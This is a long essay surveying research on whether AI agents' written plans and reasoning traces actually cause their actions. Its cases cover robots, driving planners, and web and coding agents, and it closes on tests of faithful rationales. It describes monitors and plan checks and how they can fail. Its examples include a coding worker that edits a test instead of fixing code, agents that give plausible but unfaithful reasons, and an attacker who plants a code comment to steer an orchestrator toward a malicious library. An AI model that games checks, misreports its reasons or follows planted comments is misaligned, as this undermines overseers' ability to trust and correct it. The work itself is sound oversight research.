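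These plots are informative because the researchers knew what the robot was supposed to be doing and had matching runs for comparison. If the robot were pursuing a goal nobody had tested, its path on the plot would be unfamiliar, and the overseer wouldn't know what it meant. If she could read "pick up the green socks" instead, she could immediately object that the owner had asked for the yellow ones. She could also correct a wrong sentence by rewriting it, which she couldn't do with a vector.

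### Whether to keep the text

The builders' case is partly about timing. A sentence such as "first complete subtask 1, then subtask 2" covers many chunks of movement and does little to help the robot choose the one it needs now. Writing the sentence also takes time, and the scene changes meanwhile. Gao and colleagues point out that a geometrically correct target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. A robot can keep moving while it computes its next decision, but it then needs a way to determine when new observations should replace the old action sequence.

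The other part is bandwidth. Wu and colleagues think language conveys poorly the exact geometry and dynamics that movement requires. As a rough comparison, two codes of 128 numbers can hold 4,096 bits if each number takes 16 bits, while a subtask of eight word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold at most about 133. A trained model won't use all of either capacity, but such a short subtask clearly can't specify where each finger goes.

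Language-model developers face a similar temptation. Davies and Bearman expect that removing the text bottleneck could make models significantly more efficient and capable, although no developer had confirmed using such a design in a frontier model when they wrote. They argue for keeping the text because almost everything else depends on having a trace to score for legibility, test for faithfulness or give to a monitor. They also cite a proposal by Shah and Dragan that would require developers to show that a move away from text had not made their model harder to monitor.

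For robots, the two sides conflict less than they may seem to. The builders' argument is strongest for decisions that last a fraction of a second, which are too brief for an overseer to read a sentence about each one. A planner that names a new subtask every few seconds loses little by using English, and Wu and colleagues still give their robot its instruction in English. A robot that used written subtasks at the higher level and vectors at the lower level would lose little of the oversight that people can realistically exercise.

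Coding agents have less to gain from vectors than robots do, since nothing physical goes wrong while an orchestrator writes a sentence, and their overseer would lose much more. If the orchestrator sent its workers vectors, she could still see which files they changed, but she would have no readable record of what it had asked them to do, such as "fix the date parser, then run the tests".

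## Whether the written plan causes the action

An instruction in plain English is useful to an overseer only if it affects what the executor does. Suppose a robot writes "pick up the plate" and then picks up the plate. The sentence may have caused the movement, or the sight of a dirty plate may have caused each separately. Someone watching can't tell these cases apart, because the words and the movement are the same in both.

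An overseer can test whether a robot's written plan causes its action by rewriting the plan. If she changes "pick up the plate" to "pick up the cup" and the arm still goes for the plate, then crossing out a bad plan won't stop the robot from carrying it out. Causal dependence is the degree to which changing the plan, with all else fixed, changes the action. Researchers measure it in roughly this way, by overwriting the plan while an agent is running and recording what the agent does.

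### The path around the text

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe an agent that writes before it acts as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\;\pi(z \mid o)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the probabilities of the agent's outputs. The observation $o$ is everything the agent receives, such as camera images and, in many designs, the user's request. The agent first writes the text $z$ based on $o$, then chooses the action $a$ based on both $o$ and $z$.

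This equation holds for any agent that produces a text and an action, because any joint probability factors this way. It therefore doesn't show that the agent acts on what it writes. If $\pi(a \mid z, o)$ had the same value for every $z$, the text would have no effect on the action, and the equation would still be true.

The plan text can have no effect on the action because $o$ appears in both factors. An executor needs to see the kitchen, since "pick up the plate" doesn't specify where the plate is. But the image that shows where the plate is may also make the next chore obvious. Developers usually train executors on demonstrations in which the plan, the scene and the movement all match, so an executor can learn to produce the right movement from the scene alone, and ordinary training doesn't penalise it for ignoring the plan.

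Withholding the user's request from the executor, as π0.5 does, only partly closes this path, because the robot can still infer the chore from its camera images.

### A definition based on overwriting

Foutter and colleagues call a policy mechanistically faithful if its action computation runs through the text. They work on self-driving cars and divide the text into stages $z_1, \ldots, z_K$. Their own model has three stages: a description of the scene, a justification for the next move, and a named manoeuvre such as "turn right". The policy is mechanistically faithful if, for every stage $k$ and every replacement text $r$,

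$$\pi\big(a \mid o,\, z_{<k},\, do(z_k \leftarrow r)\big) = \sum_{z_{k+1},\ldots,z_K} \pi(z_{k+1},\ldots,z_K \mid r)\;\pi(a \mid z_K)$$

The left side is the distribution of actions after someone overwrites stage $k$ with the replacement $r$, written $do(z_k \leftarrow r)$, and leaves the observation $o$ and the earlier stages $z_{<k}$ unchanged. On the right side, the agent writes the remaining stages starting from the replacement, then chooses its action based only on the last stage. The sum covers every continuation the agent might write, weighted by its probability.

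The right-hand side omits $o$ and the earlier stages, so after the overwrite the agent has to behave as if the new text were its only input. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if staying in lane would have suited the road ahead better.

Taken literally, this is too strict for most robots. An arm that acted only on the instruction "pick up the plate" would have to reach for the plate without seeing it. A usable version would let the plan determine what the executor does and the observation determine how it does it. Drawing that boundary takes some judgement. Steering around a vase is clearly part of "how", but choosing a different plate because the first is hard to reach could be either.

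Foutter and colleagues also prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always produces text consistent with its actions, assuming a perfect judge of consistency. The converse is not true, because an agent can write entirely consistent text while computing its action another way. A long record of matching plans and actions therefore gives an overseer weaker evidence than it seems to that the plans cause the actions. Foutter and colleagues consider interventions generally impractical to train on directly, so they train a critic to score consistency instead.

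### Correcting a robot in words

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on a physical robot. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model to write out a plan, the current subtask, a simple movement such as "move left", and the positions of its gripper and the objects in view, and then to output an action.

The correction test used three kinds of task on which the robot averaged only 32% success, such as picking up an unfamiliar object. A person could interrupt once per attempt with a remark like "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning trace to fit the remark, and the robot acted on the rewritten version for the next five steps. Success rose to 80%. Two models that don't write out their reasoning improved less when they received the same kind of correction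 through their instructions.

This was good evidence that the written text could affect the arm's movements. However, every correction was meant to help, and the user's instruction was already correct, so the rewritten text never conflicted with it. The test also doesn't show how much the robot relies on its text when nobody intervenes. In one failed attempt, the trace labelled a hammer as a screwdriver and the arm reached for the hammer. The wrong label may have caused the arm's movement, or the same visual mistake may have caused both. Zawalski and colleagues found that the text and the actions often correlated strongly, but they warned that the model could write one plan and follow another.

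### Giving the robot two conflicting texts

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) made the user's instruction and the model's reasoning trace conflict. They used DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model with 2.9 billion parameters. Before each chunk of ten actions, it writes a short trace that describes the scene and ends with an instruction such as "Turn the knob on the stove." It then generates the movements from the camera image, the user's instruction and the trace. Although one model writes the trace and generates the movements, the end of the trace serves as a planner's instruction to an executor.

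The main test used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks in the same scene. The image doesn't show whether the robot should turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate, so the robot has to get the goal from language. To make a text wrong, software replaced every object name with another from a fixed list. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

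Each row below covers 600 attempts.

| User's instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 97.3% |
| right | wrong | 76.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 11.5% |
| wrong | right | 59.3% |

When both texts were wrong, the model had written its own trace from the wrong instruction. To pair a wrong instruction with a right trace, Trinh and colleagues ran the model on the right instruction, kept its trace and discarded its movements. They then gave the model that trace with the wrong instruction, and repeated this for every chunk.

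A wrong instruction and a matching trace lowered the success rate by 85.8 percentage points. Supplying the right trace recovered 47.8 of those points, or about 56%. Success rose on all ten tasks, by amounts ranging from 10 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 86.7 for turning on the stove. Since the instruction and the starting scene were the same in both conditions, this is strong evidence that the content of the trace affects the movement.

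But success was still 38.0 points lower than when both the instruction and the trace were correct. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points because they hypothesized that the trace determines which object the robot acts on and that the instruction matters little once the trace exists. The hypothesis failed by the criteria they had written down in advance.

An overseer reading only the traces in these runs would have seen a plan for the right task each time, yet the robot failed in about 41% of attempts. The most natural explanation is that the wrong instruction affected the movement directly, since the model reads the instruction again when it generates actions. Some failures may instead have happened because the model performs worse when the instruction and trace conflict, or because the method of inserting the trace left duplicate markers around it. Trinh and colleagues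 found that insertion had a fairly small effect on the one movement they checked, but they didn't measure its effect on success.

The results with a right instruction and a wrong trace are also evidence for the same path. If the movement had depended only on the trace, success should have fallen to about 11.5%. It fell by only 20.8 points, to 76.5%, so the right instruction was often enough to keep the robot on its task.

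That resistance to wrong text may be weaker than it appears, because most of the replacement names refer to objects that weren't in the scene. Trinh and colleagues rendered five of these attempts at turning on the stove. In three, the trace named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was there, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Five attempts can only suggest a pattern, but if it holds, a wrong plan that names something within reach is much more dangerous than the average drop of 20.8 points implies.

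Compared with having both texts wrong, having only the instruction right added 65.0 points, having only the trace right added 47.8, and having both right added 85.8. The two separate gains add up to more than 85.8, so each text can partly make up for an error in the other. The comparison is rough, because the software chose replacement names separately for each attempt in one case and once per task in the other. A text that can correct an agent can also mislead it, so a user whose request was wrong should fix both the request and the trace. If she fixes only the trace, the request will still pull the arm the other way.

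### When the scene gives the task away

Trinh and colleagues had earlier measured the effect of a wrong trace on all four LIBERO task sets. It lowered performance by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal and by between 3.2 and 6.2 points on the others. The drop was 4.7 points on LIBERO-Long, where eight of the nine scenes appear in only one task, so a robot that recognises the scene can usually work out the task without reading anything.

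This is the path through $o$ again, this time by way of the camera. It suggests that text will have the least influence over a robot doing routine chores in familiar surroundings. But an overseer may well want to use the text then, for example to tell the robot to leave the dirty plates alone today. Her instruction would have to override what the robot has learned to do when it sees dirty plates.

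Models also differ in how closely their actions follow the written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues that paired reasoning traces with mismatched instructions. One model, GraspVLA, completed the task described in the trace in 94.2% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction. A developer therefore can't assume that the figures for DeepThinkVLA apply to another robot.

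### An executor that ignored its planner

DeepThinkVLA uses one model to write and act. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a system with a separate planner and executor, which they built from π0.5. Its plans are lists of up to seven waypoints, each giving a target position for the arm, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and the number of steps to take. The executor receives one waypoint at a time, along with the camera images and the user's instruction.

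They measured how much the executor relied on the target position in two ways. The sensitivity $S$ compares the effect of changing the target with the effect of chance:

$$S(\delta) = \frac{\operatorname{med}\,\lVert \pi_L(\cdot,\, q+\delta;\, \epsilon) - \pi_L(\cdot,\, q;\, \epsilon)\rVert}{\operatorname{med}\,\lVert \pi_L(\cdot,\, q;\, \epsilon') - \pi_L(\cdot,\, q;\, \epsilon)\rVert}$$

Here $\pi_L$ is the executor, $q$ is the target position, and $\delta$ is a change to that position. The dot stands for the other inputs, which stay fixed. Like π0.5, the executor generates each movement by refining random noise $\epsilon$. A fresh draw of that noise is written $\epsilon'$. The double bars measure how far apart two movements are, and "med" is the median over many movements. The numerator measures the effect of changing the plan, and the denominator measures the effect of drawing new noise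 with the plan unchanged. At 100%, the two effects are equally large.

The utility $U$ is the loss of success when someone erases the targets:

$$U = SR(P) - SR(\tilde{P})$$

$SR$ is the success rate, $P$ is the original plan, and $\tilde{P}$ is the same plan with each target replaced by the arm's current position. An executor that followed $\tilde{P}$ would keep the arm still.

In the original system, erasing the target effectively turned the plan into an order to stay put, but this changed the arm's movement only 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did. It also had no net effect on the success rate, which was 91.0% on LIBERO-Long with the plan intact. Swapping the main camera image changed the movement 2.81 times as much as drawing new noise did, and swapping the instruction changed it 1.58 times as much.

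The executor did follow the plan to some extent on how long to move, but it almost ignored the plan on where to go. Adding four steps to a waypoint's duration changed the movement 19% as much as new noise did. An overseer who tested the plan only by changing the durations could easily have concluded that the robot was following the whole plan.

Xie and colleagues then tried to make the executor depend on the target, and trained two more versions with different results:

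| Version | Sensitivity to erased target | Success with intact plan | Success lost when targets are erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 91.0% | 0.0 points |
| Target fed into every layer, no limits | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| Target fed into every layer, with limits | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

Feeding the target into every layer of the executor made it respond strongly to the target but left it nearly useless at the task. In the training demonstrations, the movements the executor has to output add up to approximately the distance from the arm's position to the target. The executor could therefore do well in training by dividing that distance over the available steps, without using the cameras much. Its response to a changed image fell to 27% of the original level, and every failed attempt ran out of time.

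To discourage this shortcut in the better version, Xie and colleagues added random errors to the target during training and left it out 15% of the time, so the executor still had to look at the image. They also applied the extra connection mainly to the coarse, early stages of generating a movement. The executor kept 82% of its original response to the image, and erasing the targets now lowered performance by 7.4 points.

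This is a real improvement, but the system still succeeded 88.8% of the time without the targets, using only the images and the instruction. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, and in a trial on a physical two-armed robot, the change raised successes only from 46 to 51 out of 60. I think the most important finding for an overseer is that a system with a planner and an executor can succeed 91% of the time even when the planner's targets have almost no effect on the executor's actions.

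These plans are lists of numbers that nobody would audit by eye, but the same problem can arise with plans written in sentences. The executor ignored its targets because the images and the instruction already predicted the demonstrated movements, so it could learn those movements without the plan. That would be equally true if the plan were in English. A sentence might be even easier to ignore, since it contains less information about how to move. But a sentence can specify which of several possible goals to pursue, and Trinh and colleagues found that text had the most influence where the scene left the goal open.

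*ARC* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robots that do use language. It examines attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. In models trained to write reasoning traces or subtasks, the part that generates movement gave most of its attention to the image and little to the text. So a model can learn to write good sentences while predicting its movements from vision. Attention is weaker evidence than an overwriting test, because a model can attend to a word without the word changing what it does.

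### Training the text to matter

Developers can train an agent so that its actions depend more on the written plan. *ARC* describes retraining the same base model on traces that connect the current situation to the intended effect and the action, and mention what to avoid. After this retraining, the part of the model that generates movement attended substantially more to the text.

In *DeepThinkVLA*, which introduced the model Trinh and colleagues tested, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) rewarded results instead. They first trained the model to imitate written reasoning and demonstrated movements. When they changed the limits on the simulated robot's joints, the model's success rate fell by 32.0 points, compared with 31.6 for a model that wrote no reasoning. Yin and colleagues conclude that the imitated reasoning played no part in adapting to the change. They may be right, but the other model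 also generates its movements differently, so the similar losses don't prove that the reasoning had no effect.

They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it completed a task. The loss under the changed joint limits shrank to 24.4 points. Hiding the text from the model increased the loss by 3.3 points, to 27.7. That is much less than the 20.8-point drop caused by a wrong trace in the experiment by Trinh and colleagues. But the tests differ, because a model with no trace can still use the image and the instruction, whereas a wrong trace can send it to the wrong object.

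In a separate comparison, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same architecture with and without written reasoning. Average success on LIBERO was 97.0% with written reasoning and 93.8% without. Written reasoning helps this robot, but it can do most of these tasks without it.

The reward depended on completing the task and keeping to the required format, not on what the text meant. Such training can strengthen the link between text and action without making the text more accurate. Because training can change this link, a developer can't tell from a diagram of the system how much its actions depend on its plans. Two robots with the same planner, executor and connections can depend on their plans to very different degrees, and one robot's dependence can change between rounds of training.

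### The same test for software agents

Comparable experiments on the plans of coding agents are harder to find. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigates a small text map. The agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it writes a reasoning trace and then moves left, right, up or down.

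Okcu and colleagues inserted the beginning of a reasoning trace from one decision into another, then forced the agent to choose a move. The move tended to follow the inserted reasoning. Editing the model's internal activations gave them much less control. These results are encouraging for oversight through text, although the experiment changed the agent's own reasoning, not a plan passed to a separate executor.

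Okcu and colleagues forced the agent to choose a move at many points in each trace to find when its preferred move stopped changing. This typically happened about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text explicitly committed to a move, the preference had almost always settled before that commitment, typically 523 tokens earlier. An overseer who waits for the commitment may therefore be reading about a choice the agent has already made.

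A developer could test this more directly on an orchestrator and its workers by keeping the code and the failing tests the same, replacing "fix the date parser" with "fix the currency parser", and recording which files the worker opens. Coding workers may well depend on their plans more than robots do, because a worker in a system like Cursor's starts from a written task and doesn't consider the whole project, so it has fewer other sources for its goal. But it still has the code, and a failing date test is a strong hint about what needs doing, much as a dirty plate is to a household robot.

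She should also test the part of the plan she is relying on. In the edited-test example, the word "date" probably mattered a lot, but "fix the parser" may have mattered very little. She could replace "fix the parser" with "change the expected value" and compare the worker's edits. If the worker changes the expected value under both instructions, approving the careful wording and rejecting the careless one would have made no difference to the code.

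## Whether the action carries out the written plan

Plan–action agreement means that the executor brings about what the plan described. An overseer can measure it by comparing the plan with the result. Measuring causal dependence is harder because someone must rewrite the plan and run the agent again.

An action can depend on the written plan without agreeing with it, or the reverse. Suppose two robots have the plan "put the cup on the shelf". In the first robot, the plan fully controls the arm, but the gripper is clumsy and the cup ends up on the floor. Its action depended on the plan but didn't agree with it. The second robot ignores the plan and puts the cup on the shelf because it learned to do that whenever it sees a cup. Its action agrees with this plan, but it would do the same if the plan were "leave the cup where it is".

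The second robot has the better record, but the first is easier to oversee because its owner can stop it by crossing out the plan.

### Correct plans and wrong movements

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to alternate between writing and moving. Each time it writes, the model lists the steps of the task, the steps already completed and the next one, such as "pick up the soup". When trained and tested on the same ten long simulated tasks, it wrote correct plans every time. It still failed in 8% of its attempts, mostly because its movements didn't carry out the plan. In one failure, the text was about the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

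Someone reading only the text could not have told those failures from the successes. Wu and colleagues call the mismatch a lack of faithfulness, but they are measuring whether the action matches the plan. A robot that reaches for the soup and misses fails that measure, even though it may have been acting on exactly the text it wrote.

Their remedy is to check movements against the plan before the robot makes them:

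1. After the model writes its next step, it generates ten candidate action sequences, each from fresh random noise. Each sequence runs until the model is ready to write again.
2. A simulator plays out each sequence in its own copy of the scene. This happens alongside the first stage, because the model needs to see the result of one movement before it can generate the next.
3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, receives the written step, a picture from the start of the task and pictures of the predicted result. It answers yes or no to whether the sequence achieved the step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that gets a yes.

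The table gives average success rates for a version trained on a larger set of tasks, with 50 attempts at each test task.

| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned skills | 38% | 53% |

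The check can only choose among the movements the model proposes. In the version trained on just ten tasks, it didn't help with new combinations of skills, where success was 18% without the check and 16% with it.

The gains also depend on very accurate predictions. In these tests, the robot acted in the same kind of simulator that predicted the results, and it continued from the final state of the selected run. In effect, it got up to ten tries at each step and kept the first that looked right. A robot in a real kitchen would need a learned model of how objects move, or a digital copy of the room, and either would sometimes be wrong.

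GPT-4o makes mistakes too, particularly about whether the gripper is touching an object and about objects hidden behind others. Some invented numbers show when this matters most. Suppose the verifier says yes to 90% of good sequences and 10% of bad ones. If half the candidates are good, 90% of the sequences it accepts are good. If only 5% are good, the figure falls to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

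A "yes" answer is least informative when the robot is doing a task it is bad at, and that is when an overseer would most like to rely on the answer.

The verifier also sees only the beginning and end of the action, so a robot that knocked over a glass on the way to the soup could pass if the glass was out of view. Because the check compares movements with the plan, not with the user's request, it would help a robot carry out a bad plan.

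### A car's explanation and its path

Self-driving cars allow a closer comparison, because some driving models write out their reasons and then output a path. Foutter and colleagues examined two versions of NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo, an earlier one trained on annotated demonstrations and a later one also trained with reinforcement learning. For 200 driving samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions gave different explanations and whether each explanation fitted the scene. They separately calculated which version's path was closer to the expert driver's.

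The later version often had a better path even when its explanation had stayed the same or become worse. Its sideways error fell most reliably when its explanation had also improved, but the pattern was weak, and some of the six categories contained few of the 200 samples. Still, a developer who sees a car's driving improve shouldn't assume that its explanations have improved too.

Foutter and colleagues then defined five consistency checks for their own planner, which writes its three stages of text before outputting 24 points along a six-second path. The failures in the table are invented.

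| Check | An example of failing it |
|---|---|
| The scene description fits the camera image | it includes a red light that isn't there |
| The justification fits the scene description | it is about a cyclist, and the described road is empty |
| The manoeuvre fits the justification | the justification is about waiting, and the manoeuvre is "pass" |
| The path fits the manoeuvre | the manoeuvre is "turn right", and the path goes straight |
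| The path fits the justification | the justification is about slowing down, and the speed rises |

The last two checks measure whether the action agrees with the plan. The fifth covers paths that match a broad label such as "lane keeping" but contradict the reason given for it.

To apply the checks at scale, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 records, some with contradictions they had planted. On a sample of 100, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce Gemini's labels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples) was 87%. They used Pinocchio's scores as part of the reward when training the planner.

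These are the results on about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, a country that was not in the training data:

| Planner's training | Average path error | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits justification | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Also rewarded for its path | 4.17 | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Also rewarded for its path and by Pinocchio | 4.32 | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

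Rewarding consistency made the text and the path agree much more often, but path error was about 4% higher than when only the path was rewarded. The best planner still failed at least one check in almost 39% of scenarios. Some of its improvement may reflect closer agreement with the judgments of Gemini, which scored these results and supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio.

The results were much worse in emergencies. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained planner changed its path appropriately in 21 of them (31.8%), and its reasoning responded to the hazard in 12, but its reasoning correctly accounted for its path in only 5. They describe this as 1.6 times the rate of the strongest rival, a difference of about two scenes. The more worrying result for an overseer is that in 16 scenes the planner responded sensibly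 to the hazard without giving a matching explanation.

### What a clean record leaves open

Foutter and colleagues call passing the checks necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness, because a planner could pass all five while computing its path directly from the image. Even the claim that passing is necessary assumes that an action computed from the text will fit the text. The clumsy robot that dropped the cup would fail a check on its results even though the plan controlled its arm. The overseer can therefore learn from a failed check that something went wrong, but not whether the executor ignored the plan or carried it out badly. To find out, she would have to rewrite the plan and see whether the executor's behaviour changed.

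### Software agents that depart from their plans

Web agents have the same trouble carrying out good plans. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. To separate bad planning from bad execution, they gave the executor plans based on expert annotations. The best of three small models completed every step in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks, as judged by a language model. Larger models would probably do better.

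Of the same model's actions, 34.2% had no effect on the page, and 16.7% led outside the website the task required. An agent that leaves the required website may still find the right answer elsewhere, so an overseer who checks only the answer will miss that the agent departed from the plan. This matters if she approved the plan because it kept to a website she trusted.

Aghzal and colleagues also let agents revise their plans once after failing a step. This substantially improved success, although the revised plans matched the human ones less closely. An agent that can rewrite its plan can always raise its agreement score by changing the plan to fit what it is already doing. The overseer should therefore compare the action with both the plan she approved and the latest one.

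For coding agents, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured agreement with a plan of four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and test the fix. Developers put this plan in the agent's prompt, so a person is the planner here. The measure multiplies three fractions and takes the cube root:

$$PC = (PPC \times POC \times PPF)^{1/3}$$

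$PPC$ is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. $POC$ is the share carried out in the right relative order. $PPF$ is the number of planned phases divided by the total number of planned and unplanned phases, so it falls when the agent adds unplanned phases.

The edited test shows how the measure works. The orchestrator planned two phases, fixing the parser and running the tests. The worker skipped the fix, ran the tests, and made an unplanned edit to a test. $PPC$ and $POC$ are both 1/2 and $PPF$ is 2/3, which gives a score of about 0.55. The score depends on how the measuring software labels actions. Liu and colleagues distinguish edits to application code from work on tests. If the software had counted any edit as a fix, the worker would have scored a perfect 1.

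The analysis covered 21,120 runs with four models and eight versions of the plan. Without a plan, one model, Devstral-small, still went through all four phases in most of its runs, apparently because it had learned that routine in training. When the plan put the reproduction phase after the fix, Devstral-small often carried it out before the fix anyway. The plan did have some influence, since all four models solved fewer problems without it, but a high agreement score under the usual plan is weak evidence of what these agents will do under an unusual one.

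Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models and made one of them, DeepSeek-V3, follow the plan more closely. This takes little effort, and it probably works because the original plan otherwise gets buried under file contents and error messages. But departing from the plan isn't always bad. Some agents solved certain problems only without the plan, because when they followed it they wrote a faulty test and then kept trying to satisfy it.

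*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) studies real software projects instead of benchmarks. It examines context files, in which developers leave standing instructions for coding agents, and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made in 268 projects. Average compliance across the 2,053 testable instructions was 59.8%, but this is misleading because results clustered at the extremes, with agents always following some instructions and never following others. This clustering is better for an overseer than uniform unreliability because she can find out which instructions have no effect and enforce those some other way.

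### Carrying out the wrong instruction

High agreement between the written plan and the action can also be bad for the user. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied orchestrators that send factual questions to executors with access to web search. One question was about the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. The orchestrator, GPT-5, hadn't encountered the book in training and told its executor to find the release year of a song with the same title. The executor followed the instruction exactly and correctly answered 2015 for the song, so the user got the wrong year for the novel.

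This error was common. When GPT-5 delegated questions about new books and specified what kind of work the title was, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time. In another case, it told the executor that *The Calamity Club*, also a 2026 novel, was a film. The executor found the book three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the guess. An executor more likely to question its instruction would have served the user better.

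Anyone reading the plan could have seen this mistake by comparing the instruction with the user's question, but comparing the action with the instruction would not have revealed it. An overseer of a hierarchical agent therefore has to compare both the plan with the request and the action with the plan.

The orchestrator can't easily make the second comparison, because in this system it receives only the executor's final answer. When a website refused access, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for agents that had to delegate. Stojanovska and colleagues think one reason may be that the orchestrator often receives no report that the page failed to load, so nothing prompts it to try another source. An overseer who reads only the messages between the layers lacks the same information.

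### Vague plans

All these comparisons are more useful when the plan rules out more actions. An agent could follow the plan "Clean up the repository" by reformatting the code, deleting unused files, or deleting an old branch that holds the only copy of someone's work. The overseer therefore learns almost nothing from seeing that the agent's action agrees with such a plan.

Vagueness can improve an agent's consistency score. Foutter and colleagues instructed Gemini to count a path as consistent with a justification that is too vague to make a specific claim about movement. This rule is reasonable for a judge, since a vague sentence doesn't contradict anything, but a planner rewarded for consistency could learn to write "proceeds with appropriate caution", which fits almost any path. A developer who uses such a reward should also measure how specific the text is.

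Some evaluators already penalise vagueness. The scoring guide for *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, requires delegated tasks to be "concrete, bounded, and actionable" and lists helper roles such as "check this" as a failure.

A plan can also sound specific but omit a condition that matters. In one of the web tasks, the expert's step was to search for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, while the model's was to restrict the results to years before 2015. An executor could follow the model's step exactly and return a car from 1985. Aghzal and colleagues also had the model write plans in PDDL, a formal planning language in which each step has explicit preconditions and effects. These plans were closer to the human ones overall, with 15.4% of steps matching nothing in the human plan, compared with 29.4% for plans in English. But the PDDL version of the Audi step also left out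 1992, so a plan written in a formal language can still omit a necessary condition.

Too much detail in a plan can make oversight harder. A planner that specifies every click has to predict what the page will look like, and when the prediction is wrong, the executor has to depart from the plan or fail. The overseer then sees many harmless departures and can easily miss a harmful one.

More useful details limit what the executor may change and describe how the result should look. Software can often check such limits. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* reports that 62.9% of the explicit instructions in context files could be turned into scripts that measure compliance. In the edited-test example, the orchestrator could have written, "fix the date parser, don't change any test files, then run the tests". A script that checked the names of the changed files against that instruction would have caught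 the worker. It wouldn't catch a worker that left the tests alone and made the parser return the expected value for that one date. To catch that, someone would have to read the new parser code or try it on other dates.

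## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An executor can carry out a plan exactly even when the planner's stated reason for it is false. Comparing the plan with the action won't reveal that the reason is false.

Suppose the developer gives up on the old date parser and asks the orchestrator to replace it with an existing library. Libraries A and B would both work. Years ago, a senior engineer wrote in a code comment that she preferred B. The orchestrator writes, "replace the parser with library B because it supports more date formats, don't change any test files, then run the tests". The worker does all of this, the tests pass, and the list of changed lines matches the plan.

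Now someone deletes the engineer's comment and reruns the orchestrator with everything else the same, and it chooses A "because it has a simpler interface". If that happens reliably, the comment determined the original choice. B may really support more formats, and the overseer can confirm that in the documentation, but that was not why the orchestrator chose it.

This has done no harm so far, because B works. But the stated reason will mislead the overseer if she uses it to predict what the orchestrator will do next. She expects it to compare libraries on their merits, so she doesn't worry about who can write comments in the code. An attacker may only need to leave a comment recommending a malicious library to get the orchestrator to install it.

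### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) say that the steps in written reasoning must be sound, that the conclusion must depend on them, and that they must include all the causes that mattered. They suggest testing for dependence by replacing a statement with its opposite. If someone changes the orchestrator's reasoning to "B supports fewer formats" and it still chooses B, the number of formats was irrelevant to its choice.

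Their definition is stricter than the one used so far because it also requires good reasoning. An orchestrator that wrote "use B because the engineer prefers it" would be giving its real reason, though a poor one. An overseer can act on that, for example by asking whether the engineer still prefers B.

A rationale can omit a real cause or fabricate a false one. If the orchestrator compares the libraries and never mentions the comment, it has omitted a cause. If the number of formats it cites played no part in the choice, it has also fabricated one. Omission is easier to test for, because researchers can plant a cause and check whether the rationale mentions it. To prove fabrication, they have to show that the stated reason had no effect.

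### The hint test

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. In one experiment, they arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that its influence on the answer varied from task to task. The models in both studies are obsolete, but researchers still use the methods.

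Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer. For example, the prompt might add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

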